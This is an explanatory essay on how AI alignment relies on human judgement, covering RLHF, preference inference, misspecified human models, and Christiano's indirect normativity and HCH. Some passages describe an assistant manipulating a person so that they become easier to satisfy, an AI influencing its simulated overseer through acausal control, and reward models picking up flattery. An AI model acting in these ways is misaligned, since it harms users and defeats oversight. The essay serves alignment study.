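# Human models as black boxes in AI alignment: the opacity and cost of relying on human judgement

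## What a human model is and where alignment schemes use one

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to act in line with human intentions, preferences and norms. Most alignment methods rely on human judgement instead of spelling out what a system should do. Raters compare a chatbot's answers, reviewers approve an agent's actions, or a separate network predicts what such people would say and scores the system accordingly. These methods treat human judgement as a black box, which means something that gives outputs on request but whose inner workings can't be inspected. Each judgement also requires wages, waiting time or computation.

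Designers rely on human models because the behaviour they want is hard to write down. For example, a good reply to a patient who is worried about a test result should be accurate, but not so thorough that it frightens them, and how much detail is too much depends on the patient. Any set of rules for this would leave something out, yet most people can look at two replies and pick the better one. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) give this difficulty as the reason so much safety research refers to human values indirectly, through models grounded in what people say, do or approve of.

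A human model is any component that predicts, imitates or infers human judgement, preferences or reasoning. Examples include a network that predicts whether a rater will click "approve" and a network that imitates how people reason, even if nobody built it to capture what people want. A person who answers a question is not a human model. The person's answer is an elicited judgement, whereas an answer that a model gives in the person's place is a simulated judgement. Many schemes start with elicited judgements and end up relying mostly on simulated ones.

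Kumar and Garrabrant also separate actual preferences from procedures for evaluating them. Actual preferences are what people would want on reflection, and people may not have full access to their own. The procedures, such as approval, ratings, or quick judgements based on partial information, are stand-ins for those preferences, and so are human models. Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a highly accurate model of yes/no approval over descriptions of outcomes. Such a model could predict every answer correctly and still be wrong about what people want, for instance because the descriptions omitted something the raters would have cared about. Predicting approval more accurately would not fix this.

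### Five uses of human judgement

The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Once engineers have enough comparisons, they train a second network, the reward model, to score answers so that the ones raters preferred tend to score higher. Then they train the language model to write high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. The reward model does the scoring at this stage, so the raters may no longer be involved.

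The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, so 73 raters in 100 should pick A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. Training works backwards, finding the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. If 73 raters in 100 picked A, the best-fitting gap is ln(73/27), about 1.0. If ten raters who would have picked B switch to A because A flatters them, the count becomes 83 to 17 and the gap grows to about 1.6, the same as if they had switched because A was better.

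Collecting more data does not remove a bias that raters share, because only random errors cancel across many raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the Bradley–Terry model to trace how such a bias could arise when raters work in distress. Their shared working conditions would bias their labels in the same direction, the learned reward would reflect that bias, and the trained model's responses would shift accordingly. The paper uses illustrative parameter values, so it shows how the bias could arise but not how large it would be. Dropping the separate reward model does not help either. Direct preference optimisation, a later variant, trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that it depends on accurate human judgement just as RLHF does.

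A simpler idea is to copy people. *Human in counterfactual loop*, an entry on the alignment wiki Arbital, describes how this could work for supervision. Before each action, the system has a very small probability of consulting a person. Otherwise it does what it predicts the person would have told it to do.

In other schemes, such as value learning and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the system infers people's goals from their behaviour instead of asking them. To do this, it needs an assumption about the planner, which is the function that turns a person's goals into behaviour, including their biases. For example, someone who buys cigarettes may want to smoke, or may want to quit and be failing to.

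A person's first reaction is not always their best judgement, so some proposals simulate a person thinking at length. The purest version is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", in which an idealised person can ask questions of copies of the same setup.

In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a weaker judge decides the winner. The hope is that following an argument takes less skill than assessing the answer directly. Kumar and Garrabrant count debate among the approaches that build human modelling into their basic setup. Even when the judge is a living person, training rewards the debaters for winning that person's verdict, so a debater that predicts the person well will win more often.

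### Three kinds of opacity

People cannot fully explain their own judgements. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) draws on psychological research suggesting that people often judge by quick intuition and come up with reasons afterwards. It also notes that a person may hold many values but fail to recall them all, especially when the stakes are low. This fairly describes a rater making their two-hundredth comparison of the day. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite evidence that even people's reports of their own values change with details as trivial as the order of the questions. A rater's written explanation is therefore useful, but it comes from the same opaque process as the judgement it explains.

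A separate difficulty is that a designer can question a person but cannot inspect the process behind their answers. The designer can reword the question, repeat it a week later, ask for a confidence level or bring in a second rater, but these methods only produce more answers. Comparison data reveal even less because each answer is a single bit. If one rater picks A because it is short and another picks it because it agrees with their politics, the dataset records the same answer for both.

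Replacing the person with a network makes the judgement only somewhat less opaque. Engineers can rerun a reward model on the same input, change one word to see the effect, and read every weight, but the weights are hard to interpret. *Position* (2026), a call for alignment methods that mirror human reasoning, cites research in which even the highest-performing networks operate at different levels of abstraction from human thought. A network could therefore match raters' choices by a process no rater uses, and then disagree with them on unfamiliar inputs. Outsiders also cannot read the internal activations of most frontier models, so Shi and colleagues tested activation-reading methods only on Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model. Even a complete account of a reward model would not explain how the raters behind it reach their judgements.

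### Three kinds of cost

The most obvious cost of human judgement is money. Shi and colleagues compared human and AI judgement on 3,957 safety-relevant items, with and without AI assistance for the humans. Three raters judged each item in each of three conditions, which required 35,613 judgements from 416 people. The team could not afford to test both forms of assistance with both of their AI models, so they cannot say whether a difference between the two forms comes from the method or the model.

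Consulting people takes time, and a bigger budget does not always reduce the delay. The Alignment Forum version of the Arbital entry *Human in the counterfactual loop* explains why a system would consult people only rarely: machines can make many decisions quickly, while human time is expensive and human responses are slow. A trading system that waits a minute for a person to confirm each order would make few trades. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), raises the question of whether giving raters more time to reflect would help or hurt alignment overall, since slower raters produce less training data.

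Simulating people replaces wages and waiting with computation. A commenter on *Human-AI complementarity*, a LessWrong post about combining human and AI oversight, described an extreme case. A committee that reviews an AI's proposals is a physical system, so an AI that is good at predicting physical systems could predict the verdict without the committee ever meeting. This works only if the prediction is accurate. Somebody has to check it against real verdicts now and then, and each check costs as much as a real committee. The computation can also grow fast. If a simulated person consults ten copies, each of those consults ten more, and each of those another ten, one answer requires 1,111 simulated people.

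### Five bottlenecks in human supervision

Even if human answers were cheap and plentiful, they would still have to be good. In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, a group led from AISI, argued that human judgements matter at every stage of alignment training, from curating data to overseeing systems in use, and that researchers have barely examined the cognitive and social properties of those judgements. They name five bottlenecks.

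Human judgement is biased and sensitive to context. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists some of the distortions that psychologists have documented over decades. Adding an irrelevant option can change which of two others people prefer, seeing a number pulls later estimates towards it, and people stop searching once they find something good enough. Researchers have rarely applied this work to judgements of open-ended text, so how much each distortion affects preference data is mostly unknown.

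Values are also plural and contested. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) observes that when raters hold conflicting views, the learned objective becomes an aggregate of them. For example, if 60 raters in 100 want blunt medical advice and 40 want gentle advice, a Bradley–Terry model fits a score gap of about 0.4 in favour of blunt advice. The same gap could come from 100 raters who are all nearly indifferent. A language model optimised hard against that score will be blunt with everyone, even though nobody decided to override the preference of the 40. Contested values also fit poorly with the assumption in AISI's own agenda that each output has a true quality that someone could in theory know. That assumption is reasonable for code but much less so for bedside manner.

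Human attention and throughput are limited. People who supervise AI agents approve prompt after prompt so that the agent can continue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which supervisors stop looking closely at what they approve. Auditors who search for rare failures face a similar problem because nearly everything they see is fine.

People are also limited in their counterfactual reasoning. To judge an action well, a person often has to compare it with what would have happened otherwise, and people cannot fully predict the consequences even of their own actions. For example, a reviewer who approves a plan for moving a company's database may not foresee an outage that a different plan would have avoided.

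The last bottleneck is expertise. A judge who reads a model's code may be unable to tell whether it will run. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper on handing alignment research to AI, states that human approval does not indicate correctness on tasks that are both fuzzy and hard to supervise. Scalable oversight methods use limited human judgement to supervise work that people cannot fully check. They usually reduce a hard question to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. But the same paper expresses doubt that existing protocols, including debate, have a good way to combine correlated evidence. If ten easy judgements all share one mistake, their agreement provides little more evidence than a single judgement would.

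In an experiment by Shi and colleagues, unassisted committees of three human raters were right on 62.5% of items, against 65.3% for the AI model Sonnet. The scores were close partly because the team kept only tasks on which both people and models make mistakes. More importantly, the human judgements still contained information that the model's answers lacked, since the committees were right on 12.7% of items that Sonnet got wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0% of items.

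That information was hard to extract. When raters saw Sonnet's three top candidate answers, their overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%, but their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In a second form of assistance, the model Gemini split the task into parts and pre-filled most of them. Overall accuracy rose slightly, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. These comparisons between conditions do not isolate the effect of assistance, but the pattern is consistent with people relying on the help they get. The team also tried automatic rules for choosing between the human and the AI answer, in 260 configurations. Even when the best-performing rule was picked after the fact for each configuration, the results averaged 0.3 percentage points below trusting the better of the two sources.

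## Why observed behaviour does not fix what a person wants

Asking people for judgements is expensive and the answers are often unreliable, so some researchers prefer to watch what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) aims to infer a person's goals from their actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. IRL reverses this process by inferring the reward function from the behaviour. But people make mistakes, so their actions don't always match what they want. For example, someone who wants to quit smoking may still buy cigarettes.

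### Any goal fits any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, with values between −1 and 1. The planner p, which includes the person's biases, turns R into a policy, a rule that gives the person's action in every situation. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R). To rule out a lack of data as the problem, they assume the observer knows the whole policy from the start. A pair is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

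Their Theorem 1 has two halves:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
- For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

To prove the first half for any given π and R, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives, so that p(R) = π. The second half only restates what it means for a planner to be able to produce π.

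Even perfect knowledge of a person's policy therefore rules out no reward function. The cigarette buyer might want to smoke, to quit or to support the shop, and each of these fits his behaviour if the observer assumes a suitable planner, meaning the process that turns what he wants into what he does.

IRL researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward, for example, is harmless because it leaves the best action unchanged. Others disappear once an observer has watched an optimal agent in enough different environments. The ambiguity in Theorem 1 remains however many environments are observed, because a planner that ignores its reward function can match the person's behaviour in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann treat it as an instance of Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

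### One person, two foods

Suppose Ana always eats salad at lunch and cake late at night. Most people would guess that she wants to eat healthily and that her willpower runs out by the evening. That guess corresponds to a reward function that gives salad 1 and cake 0 at both times, paired with a planner that picks the higher-reward food at lunch and the lower-reward food at night.

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy. The first combines an indifferent planner, which always outputs Ana's actual policy, with a reward of zero for everything. The second combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever Ana does and 0 to anything else. The third combines an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.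 The same reversal works on the common-sense pair, which gives the last row of the table.

| Reading of Ana | Lunch: salad, cake | Night: salad, cake | How she chooses | What a helper should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy eater, weak at night | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Best at lunch, worst at night | Salad, then salad |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Fixed habit | Anything |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Always the best | Salad, then cake |
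| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Always the worst | Cake, then salad |
| Healthy eater, reversed | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Worst at lunch, best at night | Cake, then cake |

All five readings predict exactly the same meals, yet between them they recommend every possible menu.

### How bad a wrong guess can be

Regret measures the cost of serving the wrong menu. The regret of a policy π under a reward function R is the gap between the best achievable total and the total that π earns:

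Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V^π(R)

Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved for agents with corrupted reward signals. For any policy π that the helper might follow,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

So whatever the helper does, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible. For Ana, the worst possible regret is 4, which occurs when the helper twice serves food worth −1 although food worth 1 was available. Every fixed menu has a regret of 4 under some reward function. A helper that tosses a fair coin at each meal loses at most 1 per meal on average, so its expected regret never exceeds 2. Because of the bound, even a helper that has studied Ana's whole life can't guarantee a better result than the coin if it assumes nothing about her planner.

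A helper may also influence the choices from which it infers what Ana wants. Online adverts already push people into buying things, and a naive system then counts the purchase as evidence that they wanted the product. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant that is slightly unsure of a person's reward function can expect to score higher by changing the person into someone easier to satisfy. If the person is not fully rational, the assistant always gains by taking over their choices, because it can at least make them pursue their own goals more efficiently.

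### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

The half-maximal bound is a worst case, and it would matter little if the strange readings of Ana were very improbable. Scientists usually prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits their data. The most general formal version of this preference uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. If the degenerate pairs required long programs, this preference would count against them.

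The degenerate pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. Adding one instruction, "apply p to R", turns a program for any compatible pair into a program for the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each degenerate pair needs only a program for the policy and a few extra instructions, such as "return 1 if the policy picks this action, otherwise 0". Reversing a pair takes only a couple of minus signs, so a preference for simplicity cannot even separate the common-sense reading of Ana from its exact opposite.

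Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the common-sense pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. Describing it requires specifying how strong each bias is and explaining oddities, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to sway people's valuations of chocolate more than their valuations of wine. It also requires settling questions on which people disagree. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. This part of the argument is a conjecture, because proving it would require a formal definition of a "reasonable" pair, and such a definition would probably solve the original problem.

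The rest of the argument is only semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the program for the common-sense pair is the single symbol "0" and every other pair needs a very long program. Switching between two languages changes complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann respond by fixing a number c and considering only languages in which the constructions above add at most c to a pair's complexity. They have a proof for those languages but no principle for choosing c, and they call a language reasonable if its c seems low enough.

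This gap is real but probably not very important. Ordinary programming languages can reverse a sign or compare two actions in a few symbols, and a language that could express the common-sense pair briefly would already contain a theory of human irrationality.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length does not remove the degenerate pairs. Limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy pair, and limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the indifferent one. Requiring both to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but an observer could still satisfy that rule by using one degenerate pair in half of all situations and another in the rest.

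### Where the missing assumption could come from

People regularly guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone cannot supply them.

One hopeful reply is that a normative assumption may be short even if people are complicated. For example, a program could search an agent's source code for one component that scores outcomes and another that picks actions to raise the score. If it found both, it would report the scoring component as the agent's goal. The search program could be short even if the agent's code were millions of lines long.

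A poker example in the appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* shows what such a search could achieve. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he has the two remaining tens. She calls instead of folding. She may want money, and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that he has the tens. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand but lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, her code would show whether she calculated from the cards or from Bob's manner.

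This works only if the variable labelled "cards" stands for the cards. A human brain has no labels, so the simple search program would find nothing in it. Even for software, no program can correctly check in every case whether a label matches what its variable stands for. A short assumption can be enough to identify the goals of well-labelled agents, but nobody has written one that works on people. The method also requires looking inside the agent, which is impossible with a black box.

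Another reply is to learn from tasks in which the goal is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on recordings of behaviour paired with the true rewards. The network learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour, so nobody has to specify a planner, and the behaviour can include clumsy attempts or gestures. The paper proves that with enough data the method approaches the best accuracy the behaviour allows. In simulated robotics tasks, it reached about that accuracy even when the demonstrations were very poor.

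Theorem 1 does not apply here, because the known rewards restrict which planners are possible. But the proof requires that the behaviour the method is applied to comes from the same distribution as the behaviour it was trained on. Researchers know the reward when they set the task themselves, such as moving a robot arm to a target, but they can't set Ana's reward for eating cake at midnight. To apply the method to her, they would have to assume that she errs about cake the way people err in set tasks, and no observation of her meals could confirm this. This is another normative assumption, though it is at least explicit, and it is quite plausible for moving a robot arm.

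### Noisy rationality and systematic bias

Most reward inference relies on a cruder assumption, which is that people choose better options more often and that their mistakes are random. This is Boltzmann rationality:

P(a) = e^(βR(a)) / Σ_b e^(βR(b))

The sum runs over all available actions b, and the rationality parameter β sets how consistent the person is. In tasks with many steps, the expected long-run value of an action replaces R(a). If salad scores 1 and cake 0, a person picks salad half the time with β = 0, 73% of the time with β = 1 and 95% with β = 3. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula used to train reward models.

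Random mistakes help an observer infer how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Someone who prefers salad and never errs picks it every time, whether it is slightly better or far better than the alternative. Someone who errs at random picks the alternative less often the more they prefer salad, so their error rate reveals the strength of the preference.

More data does not correct for systematic mistakes. Suppose Ben values salad at 1 and cake at 0 and has β = 1, but seeing a cake makes him choose as if its value were 2 higher. He then chooses as if cake were better than salad by 1, and picks it 73% of the time. An observer who uses the Boltzmann formula will conclude that Ben values cake above salad by about 1. The standard error of this estimate falls from about 0.22 after 100 meals to about 0.02 after 10,000, so the observer becomes more confident in a conclusion that has the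 wrong sign.

Assuming a different β does not correct the error. With β = 0.5 the observer infers a gap of 2 in favour of cake, and with β = 2 a gap of 0.5. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general rule that a person whose noise level differs from the assumed one behaves exactly like a person with a rescaled reward. Rescaling by a positive number does not change which food ranks first.

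The formula fails in the same way when a person is short-sighted. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person on a grid who looks at most four steps ahead and so walks to a nearby reward without noticing a more distant one. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. Across the paper's experiments, using the wrong model of the person did far more harm than the irrationality itself.

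Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own β instead of using one value throughout. A language model estimates the probability D that bias influenced the rater's choice, and the method sets

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and a choice with D = 0.9 gets 0.02, so the second hardly affects the learned reward. The team trained models on data in which biased answers beat correct ones three to one, and the resulting models still chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained in the standard way.

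That is a useful result, but the biased preferences were simulated, and the team's questions had known correct answers. There is no known correct answer when a rater prefers a blunt reply to a gentle one. The detector also needed 20 labelled examples of each type of bias, partly because it sometimes pointed in the wrong direction. The normative assumption comes from those labels and from what the language model classes as bias.

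### How wrong the model of a person can be

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. The practical question is whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward function.

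In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. However small an error one allows in the model of human behaviour, there is a possible person within that error whose inferred reward is badly wrong, with a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. The proof constructs this person by changing their behaviour at exactly the actions the observer recorded, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

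The encouraging result needs an extra condition, log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never switch them to vanilla. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model

The error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and c is a constant from the log-concavity condition. When this condition holds, improving the model lowers the limit on the error in the reward. The condition fails in some simple navigation problems, but in Hong and colleagues' experiments with simulated and human data, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

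Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic, concluding in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. The kind of error also matters. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a model that treats people as perfectly rational tolerates no misspecification, while the Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds. As Schwarzer and colleagues summarise it, the Boltzmann model leads to the right behaviour in the long run only if people take the best action more often than any other. Ben does not meet this condition, since he usually eats the cake. His divergence from the model is about 0.46, so the encouraging bound also allows a large error in his case.

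Every standard model gets a person's preferences wrong if it assumes the wrong discount rate, the rate at which a reward loses value to the person as it is delayed. Suppose a student takes £10 now over £12 in a year because she values money 20% less when it comes a year later, so the £12 is worth £9.60 to her. An observer who assumes she values it only 5% less would put it at £11.40, and would have to explain her choice in some other way, perhaps by deciding that she dislikes the later payment for its own sake.

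Observers can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) uses the example of a shopper who picks a packet of peanuts. If the shopper never noticed a cheaper packet, a robot that assumes they saw both may infer that they like paying more. In the extreme case, the robot mistakes the person's choice for the worst option available and updates towards the opposite of what they want.

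Some errors by the demonstrator do little harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that if a demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the goal but otherwise behaves as the model assumes, the learned reward works about as well in new environments as the demonstrator would.

### Ambiguity that remains with the right model

Even a correct planner leaves several reward functions in play. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a striking example from economics. If a person follows the Boltzmann formula, an observer can set the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it:

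r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

This logarithmic reward fits the behaviour perfectly but does not explain it. An office worker might climb the stairs every day to reach a rooftop café. If the café closes, the worker will stop, but the logarithmic reward assigns value to the climbing itself and so predicts that it will continue.

Rawat and Rust report that watching the same person in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant, provided that the planner is known. IRL can also be useful without a full solution. They describe a Google Maps project that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Route choice is a favourable case because travellers mostly want to arrive and the recommendations use the same roads as the data.

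When several rewards remain possible, most methods pick one arbitrarily and act as if it were true. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the action whose worst-case loss across all of them is smallest. Suppose a helper must serve salad or cake, and knows that either salad is better by 1 or cake is better by 0.5. Serving salad risks a loss of 0.5 and serving cake risks a loss of 1, so it should serve salad. The worst-case loss of 0.5 measures how uninformative the data are for this decision, and the designer can use it to decide whether to collect more. Theorem 1 still applies to this method. If the planner is completely unknown, every reward stays possible and the helper must again choose Ana's meals by tossing a coin.

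### People who are still learning

IRL usually treats a person's policy as fixed, but people often find out what they like by trying things. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches a person learn this way, such as a film service whose user is still exploring genres.

The first case is a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. For repeated choices among the same options, the observer can predict that the learner's latest choice is the best one. If the learner's total loss over T choices is at most f(T), the observer's total loss is at most 1 + f(T). With f(T) = √T, for example, the bound is 101 over 10,000 choices, or about 0.01 per choice. But no method can guarantee recovering the full reward function. If a user settles on thrillers, the observer learns that the user likes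 thrillers best, but may have no evidence of whether the user finds comedies nearly as good or unbearable.

A learner who approaches Boltzmann behaviour reveals more, because they keep choosing every genre at a rate that reflects its value. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who fixes the reward's overall level can then recover the full reward from the frequencies of past choices. Both results require the learner's choices to converge on what they want, which does not happen with a smoker who has been failing to quit for thirty years.

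### Predicting choices in new situations

An observer who knew exactly what an agent wanted could still fail to predict what it would do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies a much easier case than Ana's, in which the agent always maximises a known goal and has correct beliefs about the effects of its actions in its usual environment.

Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. In the usual environment, A helps two patients in five and B helps three in five. The designers now want to use the AI on patients whose blood pressure a second drug has changed. Bellot and colleagues describe two causal models that the AI might have learned. Both match all the original data, including how often each combination of blood pressure and recovery occurs under each treatment. With blood pressure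 fixed by the drug, however, the first model implies that A helps one patient in five and B four in five, while the second implies that A helps four in five and B two in five. An AI with the first model will prescribe B and an AI with the second will prescribe A, but their past behaviour does not show which model each has learned.

Bellot and colleagues also derive the conditions under which past behaviour rules out a decision. Ruling one out is easier when the new circumstances were already common in the old environment, or when the agent also has correct beliefs about other relevant environments. Their Theorem 3 shows that past behaviour rules out no decision if the agent learns only that something has changed and the observer has no information about how.

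## Simulating a person's deliberation: indirect normativity and HCH

Under some proposals, designers would simulate a whole person, biases included, give the simulation time and help to think, and adopt whatever it concludes. A simulation of Ana could notice that she eats cake only when she is tired, and decide whether that is a lapse. The designers need a model that answers as Ana would, but they don't have to work out which parts of it are her goals and which are her biases.

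### Christiano's 2012 proposal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for giving an AI a way to work out what is good, instead of a description of it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, turned the idea into an exact definition in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). As far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously end terribly if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

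*Indirect decision theory*, a short note by Christiano, gives the idea in one line. If w is a possible world, then

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection

U is a utility function, a score that the AI acts to raise. The 2012 definition replaces "I" and the "idealised process" with two mathematical objects: H, a model of one person's brain, and T, a computer with unlimited speed and memory. H uses T and thinks for as long as it needs to. In the discussion of *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* (2012), the forum post that announced the proposal, Christiano expected H to begin by creating pleasant surroundings and some company, perhaps copies of itself or of other people.

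The designers can define H without understanding the brain. They record what the person sees and hears and how the person responds, then define H as the simplest model that fits the recording. Christiano describes this step in *What is paul-boxing?*, a forum thread named after a nickname for the proposal. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is not an obstacle here, because all five readings of Ana predict the same meals and any of them could serve as her H.

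The recording is finite, but H has to respond to situations it doesn't cover, such as a century alone with an unlimited computer. Two models can fit the recording equally well and still respond differently in those situations, as Bellot and colleagues' two medical AIs did when the patients changed. Christiano replies to a related worry, that minds are fragile and a small mistake would ruin the copy. He argues that a badly copied mind makes bad predictions, so observations of the real person would quickly rule it out. His argument works for mistakes that show up in the recording, but not for those that appear only later.

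H outputs a single number, which the AI tries to raise. The number can depend on what the AI does, even though a fixed calculation has a fixed result, because H can use T to simulate the real world with the AI in it and choose the number based on how things turn out. If the AI acts well, the number is high. H can also reward specific steps, such as the AI replacing itself with a better-designed successor.

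The AI never has to run the calculation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a critical blog post, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but infeasible to count exactly, though mathematicians can estimate it closely. The hope is that an AI could likewise estimate U, at least well enough to see that torturing people would lower it.

### Objections to the 2012 proposal

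H can only grade the AI by predicting it, and this gives the AI a way to influence H. Suppose the AI's design makes it protect the real world only if H outputs the highest possible number, whatever else the AI does with its power. H runs the simulation, sees that a lower number would lead to disaster, and outputs the highest one. The AI gets this number without sending H a message, because H's simulation shows how the AI would behave. People in this debate call this acausal control. The commenter who raised the problem under *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* thought it a strong argument against any form of indirect normativity.

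Another commenter answered that H should keep the AI out by taking no input from outside and not running the AI on T. The AI would then have no way to influence H, who would need the same caution about any other dangerous program. But H has to look at the AI eventually in order to grade it. The precaution therefore postpones the danger until H and its companions know enough to handle it, and it is unclear whether they ever would. A further comment describes the arrangement as a trade, since the AI controls the real world, which the people in the simulation care about, and they control the number that is the AI's only objective.

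The AI might also be unable to work out anything useful about U. Suppose the designers give it only a cryptographic hash of the recording, a short code that identifies the data but offers no practical way to recover them, and define H by a brute-force search for the data that match the code. U is as well defined as before, and the designers still know that torture would score badly under it. The AI can't discover this from the definition because it can't break the hash. Christiano answered that the AI could use people's understanding of one another, or ask them. But an AI that can't yet interpret its goal may not know what to ask.

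Christiano later accepted this as a basic concern and rebuilt the definition from questions that should be easier for an AI. The new version relies on predictions about people who live in the real world, protected by their AI, and judge only what they want their own future to look like. But someone who regrets a past decision may not report it, because doing so would steer the AI towards a history in which they never exist.

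Copying a person also involves moral choices that look technical. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out that the designers must decide whose brain to copy, at what age, into what surroundings and for how long. They must also decide whether H can feel hunger. Hungry people are less generous and think less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out, but the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, is part of why people care about one another. H would also keep the original person's biases, which isolation could make worse. Commenters in 2012 suggested that H might grow resentful, or put off the task forever in pleasant company.

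*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* (2012) objects that the proposal contains no account of how to get from people's present values to better ones, and leaves that to the simulated people. This is true, but Christiano intended it. He wanted the philosophy done by someone with more time than researchers facing a possible catastrophe. The paper instead proposes idealising the human decision procedure by its own criteria, once neuroscience has identified that procedure. That would bring back the problem of deciding which parts of the procedure are goals and which are mistakes.

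The goal in a later proposal, QACI ("question-answer counterfactual intervals"), depends on the answer someone would have given if they had received a different question on a real occasion. QACI does not use a separate brain model. Leake and Persson wrote out the mathematics in *Formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*.

### HCH

Christiano's *Humans consulting HCH* describes a person with a machine that answers questions exactly as the same person would if they also had such a machine. HCH needs only a short stretch of one person's time, repeated very often, whereas H needs an unlimited computer and perhaps centuries. Christiano considered HCH the best precise model available of a human's "enlightened judgment", though a problematic one.

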